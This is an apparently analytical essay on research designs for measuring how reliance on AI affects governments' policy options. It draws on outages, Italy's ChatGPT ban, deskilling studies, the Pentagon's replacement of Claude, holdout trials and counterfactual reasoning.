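Old records show what ministries did before AI. Researchers can also observe ministries working without AI when a service fails or a regulator bans it. The same officials then face the same problems with AI one day and without it the next, so researchers can compare the two periods even if every country relies on AI. If only one country loses access, the others can serve as its comparison group in a difference-in-differences analysis where the treatment is losing AI instead of adopting it.

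Services also fail repeatedly, so researchers can average the results from many outages. If unrelated events typically distort the result from a single outage by two units, they would distort the average of 21 independent outages by about 0.4 units.

The contrast between work with and without AI access is harder to interpret. Suppose a housing ministry estimates the cost of eight policy options a year with AI, but would have done eleven if AI had never been available, so AI has removed three. When the ministry's provider cuts off access, the disruption lasts two weeks, during which officials cannot open half their files and complete no estimates. They then go back to spreadsheets and work at a rate of five options a year, because the economists who used to prepare the estimates have left. Five is the ministry's unaided capacity, meaning what it can do without AI after having relied on it.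 A researcher who used either zero or five as the baseline would wrongly conclude that AI had added options.

An interruption leaves some constraints on policy in place. If rival countries still have AI, competition still rules out the same policies for a government that has lost access. A government that dropped a levy for fear of losing its AI provider has no reason to revive the levy during an outage, and may become more cautious. Interruptions are therefore most useful for studying the effects of AI advice.

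### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023 over privacy concerns, and Italians regained access on April 28. Programmers leave dated public records of their work on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, so economists could compare Italian programmers with those in neighboring countries who still had ChatGPT.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, compared over 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain during the four working days before Italy's ban on ChatGPT and the first four after it began. The overall output of experienced Italian programmers did not change systematically, though they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced Italian programmers were about 10 percent more likely to produce something on each of the first two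 working days of the ban, and the quality of their work rose. One possible reason is that beginners had been losing time on wrong answers they could not recognize.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (*Beyond Code*, 2025) followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for sixteen weeks and reached a different conclusion. Italians' productivity fell by 6.4 percent during the four-week ban, and beginners had benefited most from ChatGPT. Both results could be true, because Kreitmeir and Raschky recorded whether a person did anything on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues counted how much each person did in a week. A beginner without ChatGPT might work on more days and still finish less. But a study of only the first four days would have given a poor idea of the following month.

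Bonabi and colleagues also found that Italians' use of programming languages new to them fell by 8.4 percent during the ban. This comes closer to measuring variety than the amount of code does, and it suggests that ChatGPT had widened the range of languages programmers could try. A small ministry might similarly use AI to develop a kind of tax it has never designed before.

After the ban ended, Italians' reviews, problem reports and discussions rose by 9.6 percent, which Bonabi and colleagues interpret as a benefit of regaining access. But they compare the weeks after the ban with the weeks before it, when Italians also had ChatGPT. If access had the same effect in both periods, it would not produce a difference between them. The rise may have occurred because programmers were catching up on delayed discussions, or because publicity about the ban attracted new users.

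The ban also left Italians with other AI tools, including Claude, Google's Bard and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Kreitmeir and Raschky found tentative signs that more Italians were using software that hid their location. Both studies therefore measured the loss of one convenient product, and only among programmers who work in public.

### Outages and stock trading

Investors can act within minutes, so even a short outage may change what they do. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, found that stock trading volume fell significantly during ChatGPT outages, and fell more for companies that had released news immediately before or during the outage. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) describes research that found private investors' trades began to follow a measure of AI sentiment almost as soon as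 ChatGPT came out, and followed it less closely during outages.

These results show that investors were using ChatGPT, but not whether it made them more alike. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (Xiaoxue He, 2026) examined this using 21 full outages from 2023 and 2024. It compared 2,340 American stocks in each five-minute interval of an outage with the same stocks at the same time of day on the five previous trading days. Private investors' trading volume fell by 5.6 percent during outages, and stocks moved together less. Within an industry, the largest shared pattern normally explained 20.8 percent of the variation in five-minute returns, but 14.1 percent during outages. The study concludes that ChatGPT makes investors' beliefs more alike.

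Some of the evidence for this is indirect. The study reports more disagreement about individual stocks during outages, but it infers this from unusually high turnover. That is hard to reconcile with Cheng and colleagues' finding that trading fell. Stocks that trade less often can also appear less synchronized over short intervals. The study had no data on which investors used ChatGPT or what they asked it. On the other hand, some investors probably switched to other AI tools during the outages, in which case the study would understate AI's total effect.

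Trades are still the closest these studies come to measuring how similar people's choices are. A ministry takes weeks or months to estimate what a policy option would cost, so an afternoon's outage would delay the work without changing which options it chose. Researchers could look instead at work that officials or legislators produce in hours, such as amendments filed just before a deadline. If amendments became more varied whenever a popular AI service failed, that would be good evidence that its advice had made them similar. Researchers would still learn little about which policies a government could sustain for years without AI.

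### Working without AI after relying on it

Longer interruptions give people time to adapt. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked frequent users of language models in South Korea to work without them for four days and keep a diary. The analysis covers ten people, six of them students, who wrote 200 entries. They postponed or abandoned tasks, accepted lower standards in their writing, and were surprised by how long everything took. They also understood their work better and felt it was more their own, and some found that colleagues gave better help than a model.

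One student said of coding assignments, "I don't think I can do it at all without it." She had never done one without ChatGPT, so she can't have lost a skill she never acquired. Oh and colleagues think the difficulties show that people had reorganized their work around AI, and warn against treating them as evidence of declining skills.

The participants also knew the models would be back on the fifth day, and one admitted to putting things off until then. Officials would probably do the same during a temporary ban, so a researcher who counted only the options costed during the ban would mistake postponed options for lost ones. A permanent ban would remove the reason to wait and give ministries a reason to hire people. Another participant expected people to talk to each other more if the study lasted a year.

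An older experiment suggests that some of AI's effects on people's ideas may last after they lose access. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, gave 61 students creative tasks such as listing unusual uses for an everyday object. About half used ChatGPT for five days, and on the seventh day everyone worked without it. The ChatGPT group's advantage in creativity disappeared. But a month later, with both groups again working without ChatGPT, the former users' answers were still more alike, with an average similarity of 0.39 compared with 0.33 in the other group. Before anyone used ChatGPT, the figures had been almost equal.

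This is weak evidence for a lasting effect. The students had only one task in the final session, and the experiment used a model that is now several generations old. The paper's results also conflict on whether former users' ideas were more novel that day. If the effect is real, however, officials who had absorbed a model's usual list of housing policies could keep proposing them after losing access, and a researcher who saw no change might wrongly conclude that the model had never influenced them.

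The best-known evidence that people lose skills after working with AI comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel for growths. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that introduced an AI detection system in late 2021. The centers switched the system on or off according to the date, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. In the three months before the system was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of 795 unassisted examinations. In the three months afterward, they found one in 22.4 percent of 648 unassisted examinations, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

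The review *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that this was a before-and-after comparison without randomization, so the season, a longer-term trend or a change in patients could explain the fall. The later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men, but the fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex.

A Norwegian trial provides a more direct test because it followed doctors after AI was removed. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 doctors performed 5,013 examinations in three phases. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

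| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors seem to have kept some of their improvement, but the mix of doctors had changed. Three doctors with below-average detection rates did 299 of the group's 678 examinations in the first phase and only 56 of 476 in the last. Once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between doctors, the improvement almost disappeared, and they found no significant loss or gain of skill in either group. But their results are not precise enough to rule out a moderate loss. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors extends down to a detection rate of about 23 percent, which would be a fall nearly as large as the Polish one. An editorial on another study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, also calls that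 study's results reassuring. Doctors may lose some skill in some settings, but the Polish result is not a general rule.

Even a confirmed loss of skill would be weak evidence about policy choice. A patient either has an adenoma or does not, so a doctor who misses more adenomas has become worse at finding them, but there is no fixed number of housing policies for officials to find. Officials might forget how to estimate costs while the government can still afford every policy they once considered. They might also keep all their skills while rising debt makes half of those policies unaffordable.

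### The Pentagon's change of provider

The largest known withdrawal of an AI model from a government began in February 2026. The American company Anthropic wanted its Pentagon contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons, but the Pentagon insisted on using the company's Claude models for "all lawful purposes". President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth allowed six months to move Anthropic's work to another provider, according to Bloomberg's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026).

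Courts have since reached opposite conclusions about the designation, which the government made under two laws. In August, a federal judge in California ruled that it was unlawful retaliation, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington found "ample support" for the designation in a separate case and upheld it, with one judge dissenting, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

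Replacing Claude took longer than planned. Before the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, an official had conceded that a quick replacement would be difficult because competitors were "just behind" in specialized government uses, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). In March, while Claude was being used in operations against Iran, the Pentagon's AI chief told Bloomberg that it would take more than a month to begin the move (*Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). Staff had to remove Claude from each system separately, and any replacement needed security approval before it could handle classified information, according to Scientific American.

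About 90 percent of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved off Anthropic by September 10 (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Pentagon missed an end-of-August target because Claude was built into several systems, but it had stopped using Claude by early October (정 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*).

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said users of its Maven system liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster. Shyam Sankar, an executive at Palantir, which makes Maven, said replacing Claude had no operational impact, as Stan (2026) reported in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*. Both men have reasons to describe the change favorably, since Michael was defending his department's decision and Sankar's company sells customers the ability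 to switch between models. Nobody has published a comparison of the Pentagon's work before and after the change.

The case does show that a powerful government can replace a major provider in about seven months. Michael called it a mistake to have been "solely reliant on one model", and the department now uses several. A government with several providers has less reason to fear losing any one of them. But most governments, unlike the United States, could not choose from several leading companies in their own territory.

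The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was partly about policy choice. Anthropic's terms would have ruled out certain uses of its models, and the Pentagon avoided those limits by changing suppliers. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the limits did not affect any current operations, so the switch may have gained the Pentagon little in practice in February.

The Pentagon replaced Claude with other models, so this was not a test of working without AI. Some staff were becoming more reliant on AI during the move. One official told Vincent that team members could not bring work into the office unless they had run it through AI at least once. As with the two supplier blocs, comparing staff papers from before and after the switch could show only how Claude's influence differed from that of its replacements.

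### Hysteresis

Sankar also said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day used to take 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours with AI. At 40 hours a week, that is a reduction from 4,000 hours of work to four. If the Pentagon moved the other 49 planners to different jobs and later lost all its AI, one planner would be left to do the 4,000 hours of work.

A system shows hysteresis when it stays changed after the cause of the change is gone. The term comes from physics, where iron can remain magnetic after the magnet is removed. Governments could show hysteresis if they lost access to AI. A ministry that has relied on AI for ten years may have dismissed its economists, stopped training new ones and let its spreadsheets go out of date. It would need years to rebuild its staff and tools.

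Take the housing ministry again, and suppose that nothing changes after it loses AI except its own recovery.

| Time since losing AI | Options costed per year | Apparent effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| First two weeks | 0 | Adds 8 |
| First year, after the initial disruption | 5 | Adds 3 |
| Fifth year | 9 | Removes 1 |
| Tenth year | 11 | Removes 3 |

The last column compares the eight options the ministry costed with AI to the number it costs without AI. Only the last row gives the true effect, but a researcher who waited that long would also have to assume that no war, recession or change of government had altered the count, a problem that also affects forecasts.

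The error has a simple form. If *s* is the number of options a ministry still cannot develop because of disruption, lost skills or habits it acquired while using AI, and *k* is the number it can develop only because AI taught it how, then

apparent effect = true effect + *s* − *k*.

In the first year, the true effect is −3, *s* is 6 and *k* is 0, so AI appears to add three options. In a small ministry, *k* might matter more. If officials learned from a model how to design a land tax, they would still know how after losing access, so that option would not show up in a comparison as one AI had added.

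An increase in options after an interruption is therefore more informative than a decrease, because disruption and lost skills can only reduce the count. If a ministry costed eight options with AI and ten soon after losing it, AI must have removed at least two, provided that the officials were not using ideas they had learned from AI and nothing else had changed. A fall from eight to five could occur whether AI had added options, removed them or had no effect. Similarly, the finding that stock prices moved together less during outages is more interesting than the drop in trading, because people would probably trade less after losing any useful tool.

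Extra effort could also produce an increase. One participant in the diary study worked overtime to make up for the missing models, and a ministry might do the same for a few weeks to prove it could cope. It would help to know whether the increase lasted and whether models seldom suggest the new options.

Staff records could help researchers estimate *s*. Suppose several ministries lost AI at once, and those that had kept their economists soon costed ten options while those that had dismissed theirs costed five. Lost staff would be a likely reason for the lower count. But the ministries that kept their economists might have been more cautious about AI from the start, and the others might not have reached ten even with a full staff. A ministry could make a better comparison if it had kept one team working without AI all along.

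## Keeping comparison groups on purpose

A holdout is a team that works without AI so that others can be compared with it. Most of the comparisons so far relied on differences not planned for research, such as slow adoption in one country or an outage at a provider. A government can instead decide by lottery which offices get AI, so that the groups differ in other ways only by chance. This is easier with software than with most policies, because an administrator can control access for each account. The UK Government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* tells departments to consider experiments first. It suggests randomizing who gets an AI system, when they get it, or who receives encouragement to use it.

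Within one country, these lotteries would mainly measure the effect of AI advice, because offices without AI would still face any limits that come from their country's fear of losing access or its competition with rivals. The same is true of comparisons of cities.

### Randomizing the order of adoption

Large organizations often introduce new systems in stages, and a stepped-wedge trial makes use of the delay. Campbell, Hemming and Taljaard (2019), in *The stepped wedge cluster randomised trial*, explain that every cluster, such as a hospital or an office, starts without the intervention. The clusters then adopt it in random order and never switch back. One of their examples has ten clusters and five possible starting times. If ten housing offices adopted AI this way, two at the start of each year from the second, the comparison would look like this:

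| Year | Offices with AI | Offices without AI | Longest use of AI by the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | None |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 1 year |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 2 years |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 3 years |
| 5 | 8 | 2 | 4 years |
| 6 | 10 | 0 | 5 years |

The offices still without AI show how much the number of options would have changed anyway, which is L(t) in the earlier equation. Because a lottery sets the order of adoption, early adopters should not be more confident or better staffed on average, as volunteers might be.

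The comparison covers four years of use and ends when the last two offices adopt AI, but the estimate for the fourth year compares only two offices with AI to two without. The trial is therefore least informative about slow effects, such as the loss of skills as older officials retire. Leaving three years between steps would extend the comparison to twelve years, if a minister were willing to make the last offices wait that long.

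A trial like this can involve little extra sacrifice when a delay is unavoidable. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run experiments on how AI affects human performance. One interviewee described phased product launches as an underused opportunity, because companies often can't give a new technology to everybody at once.

### Long-term holdouts

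A long-term holdout stays without AI after everyone else has adopted it, so it can reveal effects that take years to appear. Online platforms have the most experience with such holdouts. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a workshop with experts from 15 platforms. In one example, Facebook left a random group of users without some of its filters against clickbait and other low-quality content. These users were more active than other users by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. A one-month study would have suggested that the filters reduced activity.

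The experts considered such reversals rare. In 95 percent of 200 tests at Netflix, two weeks of data led to the same decision as two months. But two months is very short for a ministry, and the experts agreed that there is little systematic evidence on how effects change over time. AI might add policy options in the first year, when officials use it to explore unfamiliar ideas, but remove options by the tenth year, after the economists have left.

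A holdout measures the combined effect of everything that changes for the other group. Sigerson and colleagues point out that platforms often keep updating the product during a long experiment, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one version. This limitation matters less for studying policy choice, where the combined effect of ten years of changing models is roughly what researchers want to know.

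AI will also influence the holdout group indirectly, through new graduates and consultants' reports, so the difference between the groups will understate AI's total effect. The ministry has to decide what "without AI" means, since a ban on chatbots might still allow a search engine that uses AI to summarize its results. The UK Government recommends documenting exactly how people work before the AI system is introduced.

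A very large holdout could weaken one of the constraints under study. If a third of the tax office could work without AI, the government would have less reason to fear losing its provider. A holdout is most useful if it has never relied on AI, because an office that gave AI up would start with the disruption and lost skills already described as hysteresis.

*SQR* (2018), a paper on how companies run online experiments, warns that most long-term holdouts end without anyone learning from them, and recommends using them only when the objective is clear. A ministry would need to decide at the start which options to count and when to compare them, and then keep the holdout going even if a later minister wants to end it to save money.

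### Parallel teams

A ministry could give the same problem to several teams and let only half of them use AI, rather than keep a whole office from using it. For example, eight teams could spend two weeks listing ways to lower rents, four with AI and four without.

| | Four teams with AI | Four teams without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Options listed by each team | 8 | 6 |
| Different options across the four lists | 10 | 15 |

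AI adds two options to each team's list but removes five from the combined lists. The lists also show which options are missing. The ministry needs several teams with AI and several without, because any two teams would produce somewhat different lists even if both used AI or neither did.

Each exercise measures only the immediate effect of AI on proposals, which may never reach costing. It misses any slow change in skills. The ministry could repeat the exercise every year, but after a decade the teams without AI might consist of people who had always worked with it. The exercise would then compare work done with AI to what those people can do without it, rather than to what officials would have done in a world without AI.

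The closest real example is a small study planned by Leigh and Wong (2024) in *Investigating the productivity impact of Generative AI in the public sector*. It would give 10 to 20 Australian public servants four fictional tasks each, two with AI and two without, and 30 minutes per task. Senior public servants not involved in the study would grade the answers for quality, not variety, but researchers could use the same answers to count how many different policies people proposed.

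### Assigning providers at random

If no office is willing to give up AI, a ministry can still randomize which provider each office uses. Suppose 60 housing offices draw lots for three models, with 20 offices assigned to each. Offices using the first model estimate costs for an average of eight policy options, those using the second for seven, and those using the third for five. The third model leaves its offices with three fewer costed options than the first. Because the models were assigned by lottery, alliances can't explain this difference, as they could in a comparison of countries in two supplier blocs.

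This comparison can continue as long as competing models exist, and nobody has to go without AI. But like the comparison of blocs, it misses any option that every model leaves out, and there could be many of those if models still share as many errors as the ones Kim and colleagues tested. It also wouldn't detect fear of losing access unless whole governments chose their providers at random, which none is likely to do.

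None of the three lotteries in the British guidance varies the provider, and no government appears to have tried assigning providers by lottery for policy work. A department that already uses several companies' models, as the Pentagon now does, could probably do so at little extra cost.

Randomly encouraging some offices to use AI also leaves everyone with access to it. Suppose training raises the share of offices that use AI for policy work from 50 to 70 percent and lowers the average count by 0.4 options. If the training affects the count only by getting more offices to use AI, then AI removes an average of 0.4 ÷ 0.2 = 2 options in the offices that started using it because of the training. This method stops working as reliance becomes universal, because there are too few offices left that could start using AI.

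### How many offices a study needs

A lottery makes two groups alike on average, but small groups can still differ a lot by chance. For two equal groups, the smallest difference that a study can reliably detect is about

2.8 × SD × √(2/*n*),

where *n* is the number of offices in each group and SD is the standard deviation, which measures how much offices' counts typically vary. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent, and 0.84, which gives the study 80 percent power. If the standard deviation is three options, the results are:

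| Offices in each group | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|
| 20 | 2.7 options |
| 50 | 1.7 options |
| 100 | 1.2 options |
| 400 | 0.6 options |

Halving the detectable difference takes four times as many offices. Detecting a loss of three options would take 16 offices in each group, while detecting a loss of one would take about 141. Few national governments have that many offices working on similar policies, though a large country has enough municipalities.

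Records from before a trial can make a small study more precise. If offices' earlier counts have a correlation of 0.8 with their later counts, adjusting for them reduces the unexplained standard deviation from 3 to 1.8. A trial with 20 offices per group could then detect a difference of 1.6 options. But *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a stricter standard for new claims about AI, with a false-alarm risk of 0.5 percent. Under that standard, and without the earlier records, a trial of the same size could detect only a difference of about 3.5 options.

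If the lottery assigns whole offices, counting the officials in each office separately doesn't help, because colleagues share managers and ideas. Assigning individual officials would increase the sample size, but those without AI could then pick up its ideas from a colleague's screen.

### Trials in government

The trial closest to this subject is in Sri Lanka. In *Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary to Improve Research Use*, de Silva (2026) registered a plan to give an AI platform to randomly chosen officials who draft or review policy documents. The platform searches and summarizes government documents and development agencies' evaluations, and the chosen officials were to use it from September 2026 to September 2027.

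In August, the researchers raised the number of officials from 60 to 94, with 47 in each group, according to the AEA RCT Registry (2026), where economists register trials. They expect to detect a difference of 0.58 standard deviations, which matches the formula above. That would be about 1.7 options if officials varied as much as the offices in the example.

The trial will measure officials' attitudes to evidence, their views of AI tools, how they use evidence and how much they use the platform, but it is not designed to count options. The researchers had also planned to study the text of policy documents, which might have shown whether officials with the platform wrote more similar proposals, but they dropped this in August. Officials in the comparison group can presumably still use ordinary chatbots, so the trial will measure the effect of one platform, not of AI in general.

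Other trials have parts of the necessary design. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* reports an experiment that randomized AI use among 143 staff of the Central Bank of Ireland, but only for two short tasks. AEA RCT Registry's *Bridging the Gap* describes a trial in Ethiopia that randomly assigns whole directorates of trade-related ministries. It concerns the use of evidence, not AI, but it shows that governments sometimes randomize how entire offices work. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions gave Microsoft's Copilot assistant to 3,549 staff and surveyed users and a comparison group about efficiency, job satisfaction and the quality of their work (DWP (2026)). No government appears to be keeping an office without AI to measure policy choice.

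### How METR's comparison group eroded

A government that wanted to keep a comparison group would need people willing to work without AI, and they are becoming harder to find. In February, METR (2026), a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, described how this had undermined one of its experiments.

METR studied experienced open-source programmers between February and June 2025 and found that AI made them slower. It began a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025. The 57 participants, 10 of them from the first study, described each task before starting it, and METR chose at random whether they could use AI on it. The results cover more than 800 tasks.

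| Programmers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First study | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second study, returning | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second study, new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

These numbers suggest that AI had become more helpful, but METR considers them very weak evidence of how much. More programmers than before refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Of those who did take part, between 30 and 50 percent said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without. Another said "my head's going to explode" at the thought of doing too much without AI. Some were less likely to finish tasks when they could not use AI, and one finished none of them.

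METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably led more programmers to refuse or to hold back tasks, but it believes the main reason was that they now expected more from AI.

The missing people and tasks were those for which programmers expected AI to help most, so the estimates probably understate how much time it saves. Suppose one task takes a programmer 10 hours by hand and 9 with AI, and another takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. Using AI for both reduces the total from 30 hours to 11, a saving of 63 percent. If the programmer submits only the first task, the measured saving is 10 percent.

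Nobody knows how large the bias was in METR's case, because programmers can misjudge how much AI helps them. In the first study, they overestimated its benefit by about 40 percentage points. That study may have had a milder form of the same bias. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* about withholding tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

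In a study of policy choice, even the direction of the bias from refusals would be uncertain. Small ministries that use AI to supply missing expertise might refuse to take part, and leaving them out would make AI look worse for policy choice than it is. But ministries that had dismissed their economists might refuse too, and because their choices may have narrowed most, leaving them out could make AI look better than it is.

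METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and tasks that participants cannot choose. It could also assign each person to work entirely with or entirely without AI. Participants could then no longer hold back particular tasks, but more people might refuse to join, and the study would be less able to detect an effect.

A government can order an office to work without AI as a comparison group, but its staff may resent it. In a British trial with 20,000 government employees, 82 percent of users did not want to go back to working without Copilot, according to IDM's *UK Government Trial finds Copilot is a timesaver*. In a survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent would have given up 29 percent of their salary to keep AI for a month. METR considers this weak evidence because the question was hypothetical and the salaries were estimates, and suggests repeating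 the survey with a real chance that respondents lose access for a month. It also expects experiments to become more expensive as the extra effort of working without AI grows.

### Covert use

Officials who have to work without AI may use it secretly. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI's chemical and biological risks, notes that participants can use commercial AI tools after hours or encounter AI unintentionally through search engines. If 30 percent of the offices in a holdout group secretly used AI as fully as everyone else, a true loss of two options would be measured as 1.4. The study would then need about twice as many offices to detect the loss as it would without the secret use.

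Paskov and colleagues interviewed researchers who suggested monitoring use, blocking websites, issuing restricted laptops and separating the groups physically. The researchers also suggested an amnesty at the end, when participants could admit to using AI without penalty. Removing those participants from the results could introduce a new bias, since they may have needed AI most. It might be better to keep them and adjust the estimate. In the example, dividing 1.4 by the 70 percent difference in use gives the correct loss of two, if AI affects secret users the same way it affects others.

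### Who bears the cost

Holdouts can also harm the people they serve. If AI lets a benefits office decide claims in one week instead of three, families served by an office without it wait two weeks longer for money they need. A government would find it hard to justify keeping that delay in place for years. The UK Government advises evaluators to consult an ethics committee before withholding a system from anyone.

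This objection is weaker for policy work. The benefits office can keep its AI while a small team in the ministry develops options without it. Citizens lose almost nothing from this arrangement, because ministers can use good ideas from teams with or without AI. The team without AI might not do worse work, either, since AI lowered the quality of work on the data task in the Irish trial. Officials who were used to working without AI would also be valuable during an outage.

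The remaining burdens are staff time and slower work, and each country has a reason to leave them to others. Suppose a good holdout study costs $5 million a year and its results are worth $1 million a year to each of 50 countries. The study is worth ten times what it costs, but any country that paid for it alone would lose $4 million a year. If all 50 shared the cost, each would pay $100,000 a year, though a country that refused to pay could still read the published results.

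Sharing would also make the study more precise. A country with ten offices in each group could detect only a difference of about 3.8 options or more. Ten such countries together would have 100 offices in each group and could detect a difference of 1.2, if they counted options in the same way and their offices responded similarly to AI. Money may not be the main obstacle, since METR (2026), in its lessons from a trial of AI assistance for novices in biology, describes a shortage of skilled staff as a bigger barrier than cost. METR recommends pooling efforts to build dedicated teams and ideally running new trials every six months.

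No study of offices, however many governments joined it, would measure the options that countries lose by competing with each other. A whole country could volunteer as a holdout, but its losses might be enormous. In the earlier example of permits decided only by human officials, a single holdout country would lose 6 percent of its income, and the results still wouldn't show what it could afford in a world without AI unless its main rivals held out too.

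## Evidence from inside a single decision

Records of a single decision can show that a government lost a policy option, even if no country without AI remains to compare it with. Take the finance minister who dropped a levy on AI companies for fear of losing a provider, and suppose the ministry kept dated records. An official proposed the levy in March, an adviser warned in an April memo of the risk to hospitals that use the provider's model, and the minister wrote "too risky" on the proposal in May. These documents, all from one government in one year, would link the lost option to the fear of losing access.

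This contradicts the first premise of the argument that narrowing would go undetected, that researchers can judge the width of policy space only by comparing cases. But such documents don't show how many options were lost in total. If the ministry lost three options and recorded its reasons for only one, researchers know only that it lost at least one.

The strength of the evidence depends on when someone wrote the reason down and on what else could have stopped the levy. A memo from before the decision is better evidence than a later memoir, because ministers may in hindsight blame a provider for something they wanted to do anyway. The adviser's memo would be more convincing if the ministry had already included the levy in its budget, and less convincing if lawyers had warned that a trade treaty forbade it. The best evidence would be a reversal in which the ministry hired a second provider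 and the same minister sent the levy to be costed a month later, since that would be hard to explain any other way. General remarks about keeping the country attractive to AI companies are weak evidence, since ministers say this about many industries.

The evidence in real cases is often incomplete. The Washington Post's *Inside President Trump’s whirlwind decision to blow up global trade* (2025) reports that countries offered concessions to avoid new American tariffs, and that India announced plans to scrap a 6 percent tax on foreign companies' advertising revenue about a week before the tariffs came out. The timing suggests that India feared the tariffs, but it doesn't show that India would otherwise have kept the tax. India still faced a 26 percent tariff, but that isn't evidence against fear as the motive, because a government acts on the reaction it expects.

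### Imagining the other case

Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, explains that a causal claim always needs a second case in which the cause is absent, even when researchers are studying only one case. Researchers who can't run an experiment must either find such a case or imagine one. An imagined case is credible only if historical facts and general principles, separate from the claim, support the account of what would have happened.

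One of the article's examples resembles universal reliance on AI. The major powers had not fought each other since 1945, and many scholars credited nuclear weapons. Earlier history could not show whether they were right, because no country had nuclear weapons before 1945. John Mueller, who thought the powers would have kept the peace anyway, had to argue about what would have happened after the war without the bomb. He pointed to memories of the Second World War, the superpowers' satisfaction with the postwar order and their fear that a small conflict would grow.

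Imagined cases can mislead when removing one cause would change others. Stephen Van Evera argued that the First World War would have been much less likely if European leaders had not believed in the advantages of attacking first. Scott Sagan replied that purely defensive plans might have left the powers unable to make credible threats on behalf of their allies, which could also have led to war. The imagined change must be compatible with the other facts that the argument relies on, a requirement philosophers call cotenability.

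Fearon expects specific policy decisions to meet this requirement more easily than large causes such as nationalism. We can fairly easily imagine the same finance ministry in the same month with a second provider ready to take over, but imagining the whole country without AI is much harder because its tax revenue, civil service and rivals would all be different too. Evidence from single decisions can therefore show why a government dropped one levy, but it is poorly suited to estimating AI's total effect.

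Fearon notes that the general principles themselves presumably rest on comparisons of actual cases. The argument about the levy, for example, assumes that ministers avoid risks to hospitals. Researchers could test that assumption by comparing decisions about drug suppliers or electricity companies, which wouldn't require a country without AI.

An imagined case has no margin of error, unlike a statistical study, and careful researchers who disagree about one have no agreed way to settle the matter. But comparisons of actual countries also rely on imagined cases. A researcher who compares two ministries assumes that the one with AI would have resembled the other if it had never adopted AI. *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?* (2000) argues that factual and counterfactual arguments differ only in degree, because both depend on their assumptions, their logic and their fit with the evidence.

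### Asking officials about the same proposal

An experiment can replace part of this argument. Researchers could give 400 officials the same description of the levy and ask whether it should go to costing. Each official would also read one of two statements, chosen at random: that a replacement provider could take over within two weeks, or that finding one would take a year. Suppose 60 percent of the first group would send the levy to costing, but only 45 percent of the second. Because both groups considered the same proposal, fear of losing access would be the likely reason for the gap. The experiment would work even if every official in the world used AI, because only the stated replacement time varies.

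Researchers could also include a proposal that providers don't care about, such as free school meals. If officials without a replacement provider rejected that too, they would probably be reacting to a general sense of risk. To study competition between states, researchers could tell some officials that rival countries will also require humans to decide every building permit, and others that those countries won't.

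The smallest difference the study could reliably detect was about 14 percentage points with 200 officials in each group and about 19 with 107.

Earlier studies have used parts of this design. *Geopolitical alignment* (2026) tested language models by keeping a policy the same and varying only which foreign actor supported it. *Enhancing Citizen-Government Communication with AI* (2025) recruited 214 Chinese civil servants through a paid survey platform and had them rate messages between citizens and government, some of which had been randomly chosen for AI modification. No study appears to have asked officials about losing a provider. Their answers might also differ from what they would do in office, where a mistake could close a hospital.

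### Counting the options that models suggest

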